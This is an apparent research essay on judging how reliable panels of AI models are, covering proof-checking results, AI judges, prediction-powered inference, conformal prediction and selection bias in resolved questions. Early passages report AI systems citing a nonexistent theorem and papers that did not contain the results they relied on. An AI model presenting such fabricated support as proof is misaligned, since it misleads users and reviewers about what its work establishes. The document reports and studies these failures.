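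In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on the previous batch of ten problems, and their report, *First Proof Second Batch*, already describes each failure. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles that ran on the same model passed the same five problems and failed the other five. On a probability problem, both relied on the same two unproved intermediate results and cited papers that did not contain them. The experts found a counterexample to the Los Angeles system's version of one of these results. ProofCouncil, also built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, solved the problem without using either result.

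On a geometry problem, all four systems failed in different ways. ProofCouncil labeled its solution as partial, and the Los Angeles system proved a weaker theorem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove. The Princeton system started from two false inequalities. A shared model can lead to shared errors, but it does not always do so.

Someone who compared only the conclusions would have missed all this. If a problem says "prove that X", every system will conclude X, so their agreement is no evidence for X. Agreement is informative only when the systems have to decide for themselves whether X is true. On one second-batch problem, all four systems correctly concluded that a statement was false. On another, three were right and the fourth tried to prove the opposite. The majority was right both times, but two problems are far too few to estimate how often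 it is right.

### AI judges for unsolved questions

AI models can also judge answers that no software can check, although they make many mistakes. Before Nie and colleagues used AI judges on their 500 unsolved questions, they tested the judges on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. About 13% of the answers were right. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

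| Method | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that the method accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 500 | 13% | 100% |
| Majority of five models | 328 | 18% | 91% |
| All five models | 84 | 25% | 32% |
| Two models, three stages of checks | 40 | 40% | 25% |

Even when all five models approved an answer, it was wrong three times out of four. The strictest method required both Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 to approve an answer at every stage. They checked whether it fitted the question, was factually and logically sound, and was correct and complete.

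Nie and colleagues argue that models are better at checking answers to hard questions than at producing them, but the comparison they rely on is weak. They report that o3 answered only 20% of the questions correctly but was right about 65% of the other models' answers it judged. Most of those answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected all of them would probably have scored higher than 65%.

The judges' record also looked worse on the unsolved questions. When o3 ran the three stages of checks alone, 31% of the exam answers it accepted were right. Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed the same kind of screening. Human reviewers had checked 91 of these when the paper appeared, and only 10 (11%) were right. An equally skilled judge would produce this result if only about 4% of the candidate answers were right to begin with, so the judge may not have been less skilled on these questions.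 A user who applied the 31% figure to the unsolved questions would still have been far too confident. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may well be better judges.

### Two standard assumptions that were false

The *3SUM* problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The *all-pairs shortest paths* problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists commonly assumed that no algorithm could reduce either exponent.

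In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumptions that no algorithm can solve 3SUM with an exponent below 2 or APSP with an exponent below 3. Its algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would by itself save about 1% of the work. But researchers had relied on the old exponents to argue that many other problems have no algorithms faster than the known ones.

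The evidence for the assumptions had seemed good. Decades of attempts had produced only tiny speed-ups, and researchers had linked these problems to many others by *reductions*, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. Both problems reduce to finding triangles in networks, a problem many experts considered among the most reliably hard in the field. But because of the reductions, one discovery could overturn many beliefs at once. A fast algorithm for a lopsided version of the triangle problem was enough to speed up both 3SUM and shortest paths.

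Claude found the algorithm in a session without human input, after an Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other algebraic formulas and failed. The formula that worked dates from 1981. Claude later verified the main results in Lean.

There seems to be no well-known record of AI models' answers about the two assumptions before October, so we can only guess how a panel would have done. It would probably have made a confident, unanimous mistake by calling both true, because the papers it was trained on treated them as standard.

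It's too late to run a clean poll. Newer models may have been trained on the result. Older models with downloadable weights can still answer offline, but anyone questioning them already knows which assumptions failed and may choose the questions accordingly. A single failure can't show that a panel is overconfident. If a well-calibrated panel gives each of twenty assumptions a 95% chance of being true, we should expect one to be false.

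Researchers should therefore log and seal models' answers to a long list of open conjectures in advance, as with experiments. The list could include assumptions that the October result did not disprove, such as the strong exponential time hypothesis, which implies that no method for solving a basic class of logic puzzles is substantially faster than trying every combination.

The log should distinguish answers from technical failures. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), three AI models appeared to reject a proof unanimously, but one of the three responses was an error message from the model's provider.

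### Which problems get settled

Even with a sealed log, researchers can score a panel only on conjectures that somebody settles, and these are not a random sample. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems the model had tried.

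Adamczewski and Bloom call announced successes of this kind "a numerator without a denominator". They chose a list of 68 open conjectures, mostly from the mathematician Paul Erdős, before testing five models on it with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. Further attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

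Two of the five conjectures were false. The proportion of false conjectures in the whole list may differ from 40%, because true and false conjectures may not be equally easy to settle. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, whereas a proof must cover every case.

Suppose a panel says that 1,000 conjectures are all true, and 900 of them are, so its accuracy is 90%. If mathematicians settle 20% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, the panel will have been right on 45 of the 65 settled conjectures, or 69%. If the two rates are swapped, it will have been right on 97%.

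Settled problems may also suit the models unusually well. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems did best on problems that resembled published results, and models' opinions are probably most reliable on those problems too. First Proof's problems were chosen to be tractable, and each had to have a human proof of at most 8 pages in the second batch and 12 in the third. As AI settles more open problems, more of the scored questions will be ones that the models on a panel could solve themselves.

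A fixed list of problems shows how many are still unsettled, but not what their answers are. If a panel had judged all five settled Erdős conjectures correctly, its accuracy on the full list of 68 could still be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

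## Correcting consensus labels with a small set of known answers

If researchers could choose at random which claims to settle, they could learn a lot about thousands of other claims from a few hundred answers. They could then use existing statistical methods to correct an average, such as the share of claims that are true, and to limit how often accepted answers are wrong.

Suppose a panel labels 10,000 scientific claims as true or false and calls 70% of them true. Researchers then draw another 200 claims at random from the same source and find out whether each is true. The table compares the panel's consensus labels with the truth for those 200 claims.

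| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel calls it true | 112 | 32 | 144 |
| Panel calls it false | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The panel labels 72% of these 200 claims true, but only 60% are. False positives make up 16% of the claims and false negatives 4%.

### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine many machine-made labels with a few known answers, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific measurements. Let Y be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and let f be the panel's label on the same scale. For any set of claims,

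average of Y = average of f − average of (f − Y)

The average of f needs no known answers, so researchers can calculate it on all 10,000 claims. The average of f − Y is the panel's average error, which they can estimate from the 200:

corrected estimate = (average of f on the 10,000) − (average of f − Y on the 200)

The panel's average error is 72 − 60 = 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the panel is, because the panel's error on a random sample is, on average, the same as its error on all the claims the sample was drawn from.

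Both averages come from samples, so both add some uncertainty:

variance = Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N

With n = 200 and N = 10,000, the error f − Y is 1 for false positives, −1 for false negatives and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16 + 0.04 − 0.12² = 0.1856. The variance of f is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.1856/200 + 0.21/10,000 = 0.00095. The standard error is 0.031, which gives a 95% interval of 58% plus or minus about 6 points (1.96 × 0.031).

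The 200 known answers alone would give 60%, plus or minus 6.8 points. Treating the panel's 10,000 labels as correct would give 70%, plus or minus 0.9 points, a narrow interval around the wrong value. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this in seven applications, including protein structure and plankton counting, and the interval missed the true value every time.

### Why the gain is small

The panel's 10,000 labels reduced the margin of error by less than a point, about as much as another 50 known answers would have. Adding more labels would hardly help, because nearly all the variance comes from estimating the panel's error on only 200 claims.

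The problem is that the panel's error varies from claim to claim, and the subtraction removes only its 12-point bias. A panel that is wrong on 20% of claims has an error variance of 0.1856, not much less than the 0.24 variance of the truth. If the panel were wrong on only 4% of claims, with its mistakes split evenly between the two kinds, the margin would fall to 2.9 points.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the known answers alone when the variance of the panel's labels is more than twice their covariance with the true answers. If 60% of claims are true and the panel mislabels equal numbers of true and false claims, this happens once the panel is wrong on more than 24% of all claims.

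Good predictions reduce the number of human labels needed by much more. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labelled galaxies to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Without the predictions, they would have needed 449.

### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the panel's labels count:

estimate = (average of Y on the 200) + λ × (average of f on the 10,000 − average of f on the 200)

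Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the panel. The most precise choice is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

In the example, 56% of the 200 claims are both true and called true, so the covariance is 0.56 − 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.128, and λ is about 0.6. The estimate becomes 60 + 0.6 × (70 − 72) = 58.8%, plus or minus about 5.6 points. In large samples, the tuned version is at least as precise as the estimate from the known answers alone.

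A simpler method gives almost the same number. Of the claims the panel called true, 78% were true (112 of 144), and of those it called false, 14% were true (8 of 56). Applying these rates to the 10,000 claims gives 0.70 × 112/144 + 0.30 × 8/56 = 58.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing each label with its measured rate in this way is the most precise method in large samples. For yes/no labels, this method is equivalent to the tuned version. With a panel of five, one could extend it by using a separate rate for each number of "true" votes, taken from a simple count or from a Platt or isotonic curve.

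Researchers can also work out in advance how many known answers they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers this calculation. In the example, a margin of 3 points would require about 700 known answers with the panel's labels and about 1,020 without them.

### Corrections for labels from language models

Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers, and a random 10% of the human votes served as known answers.

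Without a correction, in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, none of the 1,000 random splits of the data produced a 90% interval that contained the true win rate. The tuned correction brought coverage close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average. But the standard formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the AI judges seem to have added nothing. The judges were not much better than guessing. The share of preferred answers a judge recognised plus the share of rejected answers it recognised came to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing scores 1 and a perfect judge scores 2.

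The test also included the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which comes from estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. It uses the panel's error rates on true and false claims separately:

share true = (share called true − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

In the worked example, the panel accepts 112 of 120 true claims (93%) and 32 of 80 false ones (40%). The estimate is (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.933 − 0.40) = 56%, with a margin of about 10 points, which is wider than for the 200 known answers alone. A weaker panel has a smaller gap between these two rates, and dividing by a smaller gap magnifies sampling errors. In Chen and colleagues' test, these intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates in a hypothesis test with a fixed chance of a false alarm.

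A correction that uses several models can weight each one separately instead of combining their labels into a single consensus label. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a method that also selects which models to query, and how often, within a budget. In tests with 250 fully labelled items in three settings, it had less error than the simpler corrections at every budget. In the Chatbot Arena test, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was never the best choice, because its labels were no more strongly correlated with human votes than those of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

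Another of their tests separates bias from correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether mathematical proofs contained errors after writing 125 to 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its judgements correlate better with the truth but did not generally reduce its bias. The correction can remove the bias, so the longer reasoning was still useful.

Their third test shows how much the correction depends on the known answers being right. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote biographies of computer scientists and judged five times whether each one fitted a list of facts. The researchers treated the majority judgement as the truth. They cite earlier work in which this kind of vote agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time. But if Gemini makes the same mistake in all five judgements, the correction will move the estimate towards that mistake.

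All these corrections estimate an average over many claims. The 58% in the example doesn't show which claims are true, and known answers may not help much in identifying them. Zhang and Martinez found that when a model accepts true items only slightly more often than false ones, a labelled sample improves the estimate of how many are true but not the classification of individual items.

### Intervals from past errors

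*Conformal prediction* turns the errors on resolved questions into a range or a set of answers for a new question. It works with any panel and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Fix the panel and the rule for combining its answers.
2. Take n resolved questions that played no part in choosing or training the panel, and record how far the combined answer was from the truth on each.
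3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, report the panel's answer plus or minus that error.

Suppose a panel predicted the yields of 19 chemical reactions with errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 17 and 25 percentage points. The required position in this list is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th error is 17. If the panel predicts a yield of 40% for a new reaction, the interval runs from 23% to 57%.

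This works because, if the new reaction is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest. The method needs at least nine resolved questions for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%.

For multiple-choice questions, the method produces a set of answers instead of a range. The user keeps every answer that has at least a certain number of votes, and chooses that number from the resolved questions. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the rule, which for 90% coverage is

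(number of times the set missed the right answer + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 10%

With 199 resolved questions, the set can miss the right answer at most 19 times. Suppose that with a panel of five, the set misses it 50 times if the user keeps only answers with three or more votes, 30 times with two or more, and 15 times with one or more. Only the last is within the limit, so the user must keep every answer that gets a vote. The set then contains one answer when the panel is unanimous and may contain two or three when it is split.

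The 90% is an average over all questions, so it doesn't mean that a set with one answer is 90% likely to be right. Coverage could be 99% on the four-fifths of questions that are easy and 54% on the rest, and still average 90%. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) points out, the probability also covers the random choice of the resolved questions. It describes how often the whole procedure succeeds over many repetitions, not the chance that it succeeded for one claim.

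### Choosing an agreement level

Someone relying on a panel may prefer a rule such as "accept the consensus if at least four models agree". *Conformal risk control* extends the same idea from missed answers to other kinds of loss. For this use, the loss is 1 if the user accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so a refused question counts as no loss. The user picks the least strict rule for which

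(wrong answers accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The table applies this to the hypothetical panel of five from the discussion of counting by vote share, which answered 400 resolved questions.

| Votes needed | Answers accepted | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of accepted answers | (Wrong + 1)/401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| 4 or more | 300 | 34 | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| 3 or more | 370 | 62 | 16.8% | 15.7% |
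| 2 or more | 400 | 80 | 20.0% | 20.2% |

With a target of 10%, conformal risk control accepted answers with four or more votes, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong. This is possible because the target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the user refused to answer. Someone about to act on an accepted answer needs the error rate among accepted answers.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a method that can limit the error rate among accepted answers. For each possible acceptance rule, the user tests the hypothesis that this rate is above the target, and adopts the rule only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Trying many rules increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. One remedy is to fix the order of the tests in advance, from the strictest rule to the loosest, and stop at the first rule that fails. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*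 (2026) describes this kind of scan, with 200 evenly spaced cut-offs, for deciding which language model outputs to release.

The table shows 12 errors in 200 unanimous answers. If the true error rate of unanimous answers were 10%, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer errors would be 3.2%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the unanimous rule passes. The four-vote rule fails because its observed error rate is above 10%. The user therefore accepts only unanimous answers, with 95% confidence that at most 10% of them are wrong in the long run. With a target error rate of 5%, no rule would pass, and the user would have to collect more resolved questions or accept nothing.

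*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses a related method to reduce expert labelling. Experts label a random sample, which the researchers use to choose a cut-off for the AI's uncertainty. Experts then label every item above the cut-off. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence in these tests, that the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays below a chosen limit.

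The method was tested with a limit of 5% on news articles that experts had labelled as left, centre or right. GPT-4o could replace 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8%. A router trained to choose between the two models for each article, with a new estimate of its uncertainty, could replace 42%. Using two models was more useful here than using one, but the router had to learn from labelled articles which model to trust.

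The guarantee limits the error rate across the whole dataset, including the expert labels, so the error rate among the AI labels can be much higher than the limit. With GPT-4o, at most 4.1% of all labels were wrong in 95% of runs. Experts had labelled about 86% of the articles, so all the errors were in the other 14%. If 4.1% of all labels were wrong, roughly 30% of the AI labels would have been wrong, not much better than GPT-4o's error rate of 38% across all articles. The same calculation gives about 11% for the router. Questions that never resolve have no expert labels to lower the average, so the error rate among accepted answers matters most for them.

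Even that rate is an average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the loss averaged over the distribution of test questions. If the panel's unanimous answers are wrong 6% of the time overall, the errors could all be about one topic, and unanimous answers on that topic would be wrong far more often.

### When the known answers are not a random sample

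Conformal methods require *exchangeability*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the observations. Shuffling all the claims and checking the first 200 would satisfy this, because the order would carry no information about which claims are true or which ones the panel will get wrong. The basic form of prediction-powered inference makes the slightly stronger assumption that all the claims are independent draws from one distribution.

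Random selection guarantees this similarity. The proposal to apply a panel's track record to uncheckable claims lacks that guarantee, because the questions that resolve aren't chosen at random. The panel's procedure must also stay the same. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges, one small Llama model gave a readable verdict on only 54% of the items in one test, and the software skipped the rest. If unreadable answers are more common on new questions, agreement among all the models that answered may mean something different there.

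Comparing the panel's labels on the two sets is a useful check, but it can miss a serious problem. In the worked example, the panel called 72% of the resolved claims true and 70% of the others. It could produce the same 70% if only 30% of the 10,000 claims were true, but they were hard enough that it called 60% of the false ones true instead of 40% (0.30 × 93% + 0.70 × 60% = 70%). The corrected estimate would still be 58%, almost double the true figure, and nothing in the panel's labels would reveal the mistake.

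The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the two sets differ only in their proportion of true claims and the panel accepts true and false claims at the same rates in both. For example, if 30% of the claims were true, the panel would call 56% true. Prediction-powered inference would give 44% and its tuned version about 50%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 30%. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a correction of this kind to count plankton in images from 2014 with labelled images from 2013, because plankton made up a different share of the images in the two years.

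### Weighting the resolved questions

*Covariate shift* is a different kind of change, in which the mix of questions differs but similar questions still behave alike. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction to this case by giving each resolved question a weight:

weight = (how common this kind of question is among the new ones) / (how common it is among the resolved ones)

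Suppose the panel answered 200 resolved questions unanimously, 160 about biology and 40 about economics, and was right on 95% of the biology questions and 70% of the economics questions. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If 40% of the new questions are about biology and 60% about economics, each resolved biology question gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each resolved economics question gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted accuracy is 80%.

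Large weights make the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on a few questions. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 200²/400 = 100, so the 200 answers give only about as much precision as 100 answers drawn from the right mix of questions.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weights for prediction-powered inference. They tested the method on census data after deliberately changing the mix of men and women, and its confidence intervals covered the true value. But they knew the exact weights because they had created the difference themselves. With real questions, someone has to estimate the weights and decide which features matter. Combining several AI label sources that may not match the target population is harder still, and *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026)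 describes that problem as largely unexplored.

Weighting also assumes that the link between question and answer is the same in both sets, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. Economics questions with the same description, for example, must be equally hard for the panel whether or not they ever resolve. If only those with clean data resolve, the panel may do worse on the others, and reweighting by subject won't correct for that. The same paper covers cases where the choice of new inputs depends on the earlier data, as could happen if users saw the panel's record and then asked it mainly about topics where it had done well.

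The method fails when a kind of question never resolves, because its share of the resolved questions is zero and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every kind of question in the target set can also appear in the labelled set.

As questions approach this limit, weighted conformal prediction produces intervals that are too wide to be useful rather than misleadingly narrow. *JAWS* (2022) describes how the method gives the new question a weight too and treats its unknown error as infinite. In the chemistry example, if each of the 19 old reactions has a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 3, the new one has 3/22 of the total weight, or about 14%. That is more than the allowed miss rate of 10%, so the interval includes every possible yield.

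When no claims from one group resolve, an average over all groups can only be narrowed to a range, however many claims from the other groups resolve. Suppose a fifth of the new claims are about what an election would cause, like Alexander's question about a stock market crash, and none of them ever resolves. If the panel is right on 80% of the other claims, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 84%.

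Someone could avoid the zero by describing questions more broadly, for example by putting causal claims in the same category as ordinary election forecasts. Every new question would then have resolved counterparts, so the weights would exist. But the calculation would rely on the assumption that the panel is as reliable about what an election causes as about who wins it, and no resolved question can test that assumption.

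## Why questions that resolve differ from questions that never will

Questions about what an election causes are one of several kinds that never resolve. The table groups these kinds by the reason the people who must act never get an answer.

| Reason | Example | Could it resolve in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer comes too late | Will a pandemic kill 100 million people before 2100? | Yes, by 2100, or sooner if it happens |
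| The claim is counterfactual | How many lives would a US mask mandate have saved in 2020? | No, because nobody can re-run 2020 |
| The wording fixes no fact | Will market conditions be good next year? | Only after someone chooses a measure |
| Checking exceeds any available expert | Does this million-line program contain a hidden back door? | Often, with better tools or experts |

Some questions have more than one of these problems. The answer to the question about colds comes too late for the foundation, and people may still disagree about it in 2040. New tools can also make a question in the table resolvable, as Lean has done for some proofs too long for anyone to read. For other questions, only one answer is easy to confirm. Finding a back door proves that it exists, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

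Counterfactual questions are easy to confuse with conditional forecasts, which sometimes do resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates as an example. Forecasters could predict the US death toll from COVID-19 if the government requires masks and if it doesn't. One of these forecasts will resolve. But the difference between them isn't the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is bad. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could therefore sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

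Alexander describes a possible way around this: making a separate forecast for every combination of the other relevant circumstances. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI. But only one combination will happen, so nearly all the forecasts would go unscored. To answer counterfactual questions, researchers use simulated worlds, which they can rerun with one thing changed. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, tested human forecasters this way, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI the same way with a strategy game.

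### Selective labels

A judge finds out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge grants bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Outcomes, or labels, are known only where an earlier decision allowed them to be observed, so they aren't a random sample.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. When a human officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there were no repayments to check.

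A panel's track record has the same gap, because it includes only questions that someone thought worth settling and then managed to settle. Both are more likely when good data and an accepted method exist, and these probably help the models too.

In the following invented example, a panel of five answers 2,000 questions, and half of them later resolve.

| Models in agreement | Resolved questions | Right | Never-resolving questions | Right (nobody can see this) |
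|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 800 | 784 (98%) | 800 | 584 (73%) |
| 4 of 5 | 150 | 129 (86%) | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 37 (74%) | 50 | 26 (52%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

The panel's unanimous answers are 98% accurate on resolved questions but much less accurate on questions that never resolve. A user who applies the 98% rate to the 800 unanimous answers in the second group will expect 16 errors, but there are 216. The user can't detect this problem from the resolved questions, where the panel is 95% accurate overall and is right more often when more models agree. Rates measured on half of those questions also hold on the other half. Agreement levels don't reveal the problem because the panel is unanimous on 80% of questions in both groups. Collecting more resolved questions would only make the 98% figure more precise.

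To get an exact estimate from selective data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on much the same conditions as weighting the resolved questions, including that every kind of question has some chance of resolving. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable. For example, if every judge would refuse bail to a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no outcomes for such people. Without these conditions, the safest approach is to work out the best and worst cases, as D'Amour does for loans. In the example, the panel's accuracy on all 2,000 questions could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%.

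Selection can even reverse what a useful signal appears to indicate. Suppose 40% of patients with an abnormal heart trace (ECG) have a disease, and 10% of those with a normal trace do. Doctors test everyone with an abnormal trace. They use symptoms to decide which patients with a normal trace to test, and test 90% of those who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. Half of the tested patients with a normal trace have the disease, compared with 40% of those with an abnormal trace. A model trained only on tested patients will therefore assign a higher risk to a normal trace than to an abnormal one.

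Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in hospital data. They trained three models on the ECGs of patients whose doctors had examined their coronary arteries with a catheter. The models predicted which of these patients would need a stent or bypass surgery with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the models' AUROC for serious heart problems or death in the next 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, so they tended to rank the patients in more danger as safer.

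The two figures measure different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. But that can't fully explain the difference between them. ECGs did contain useful information about the untested patients, since models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71.

Selection can also make a panel look worse than it is, as in the example of 1,000 conjectures, where mathematicians settled a larger share of the false ones.

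### Short horizons and familiar events

Most forecasting questions resolve within months, and most things don't change much in that time. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A panel that unanimously predicts it won't happen will be right 99% of the time if the question covers the next year, but only about 60% of the time if it covers the next fifty.

The few long-range questions that have already resolved are an unrepresentative sample. Many, like the question about a civil war in Sudan, can resolve early only if the answer is "yes", so a panel that always said "yes" would have a perfect record on them. Others can resolve early only if the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100.

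Resolved questions also tend to be about events that happen often enough for their frequency to be measured. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half of which came from a single database of armed conflicts. Forecasters can use past frequencies to answer such questions, but not questions about something that has never happened. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that skill on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

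The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives some idea of what happens when past trends are a poor guide. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the results. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

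Superforecasters and experts both expected slow progress in AI and fast progress in carbon capture, and anyone who trusted these forecasts because the two groups agreed would have been wrong twice. Alexander says forecasts about AI are still too low, and reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes. One such surprise is weak evidence that the forecasts are too low, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

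### Precise questions and important ones

Questions that resolve also tend to be narrower. To make a question resolve cleanly, its writer often has to replace what people care about with something easier to measure. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on superforecasters, and his colleagues call this the *rigor-relevance trade-off*. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* gives a business example. A company cares about "market conditions", which are hard to measure, so a question writer might substitute the average US tariff on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022, which is easy to look up but may not matter much to the company's plans.

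The 2022 tournament had to make a similar substitution. People disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term. The organisers instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question will resolve, but a panel that knows little about AI could still get it right if it knows enough about Bostrom.

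Vague wording also changes what agreement means. If five models all answer that AGI doesn't exist yet, they may agree about what AI systems can do, or they may just have learned the same definition of AGI. Models may also give different answers only because they define AGI differently, even when they agree on the facts.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends asking a mixture of precise and important questions and looking for links between them. One method is a *conditional tree*, in which forecasters pick early events that would change the probability of a later one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build such trees for AI risk. A good early event has to be informative as well as easy to check. Whether the Red Sox win the World Series will resolve without dispute, but knowing the result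 wouldn't change the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe.

The links in the tree are opinions too. Suppose a panel estimates that a naval clash in the South China Sea has a 5% chance of happening next year and would double the risk of nuclear war this century. A year later we can score the 5%, but we still won't know whether the panel was right about the doubling.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tried to score forecasts without using the true answer. Their method, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards skilled forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. The idea is that if each group expects the other to work hard and be honest, the best way to match the other group is to look for the truth.

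They first tested this on ten questions that resolved within four weeks, with 1,284 people recruited online. Participants rewarded for matching superforecasters had about the same median accuracy as those rewarded for being right, and did better than those with no such reward. They did slightly worse than those rewarded for being right on another measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates. The researchers then asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19.

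This is very close to step three of the proposal, with people instead of AI models. The method worked on questions that resolved within weeks, and the researchers then applied it to questions that will never resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that two teams may converge because they share a misconception. That seems more dangerous with AI models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were much better at predicting one another's votes than at judging whether they were right. Such models could do very well at reciprocal scoring while making the same mistakes.

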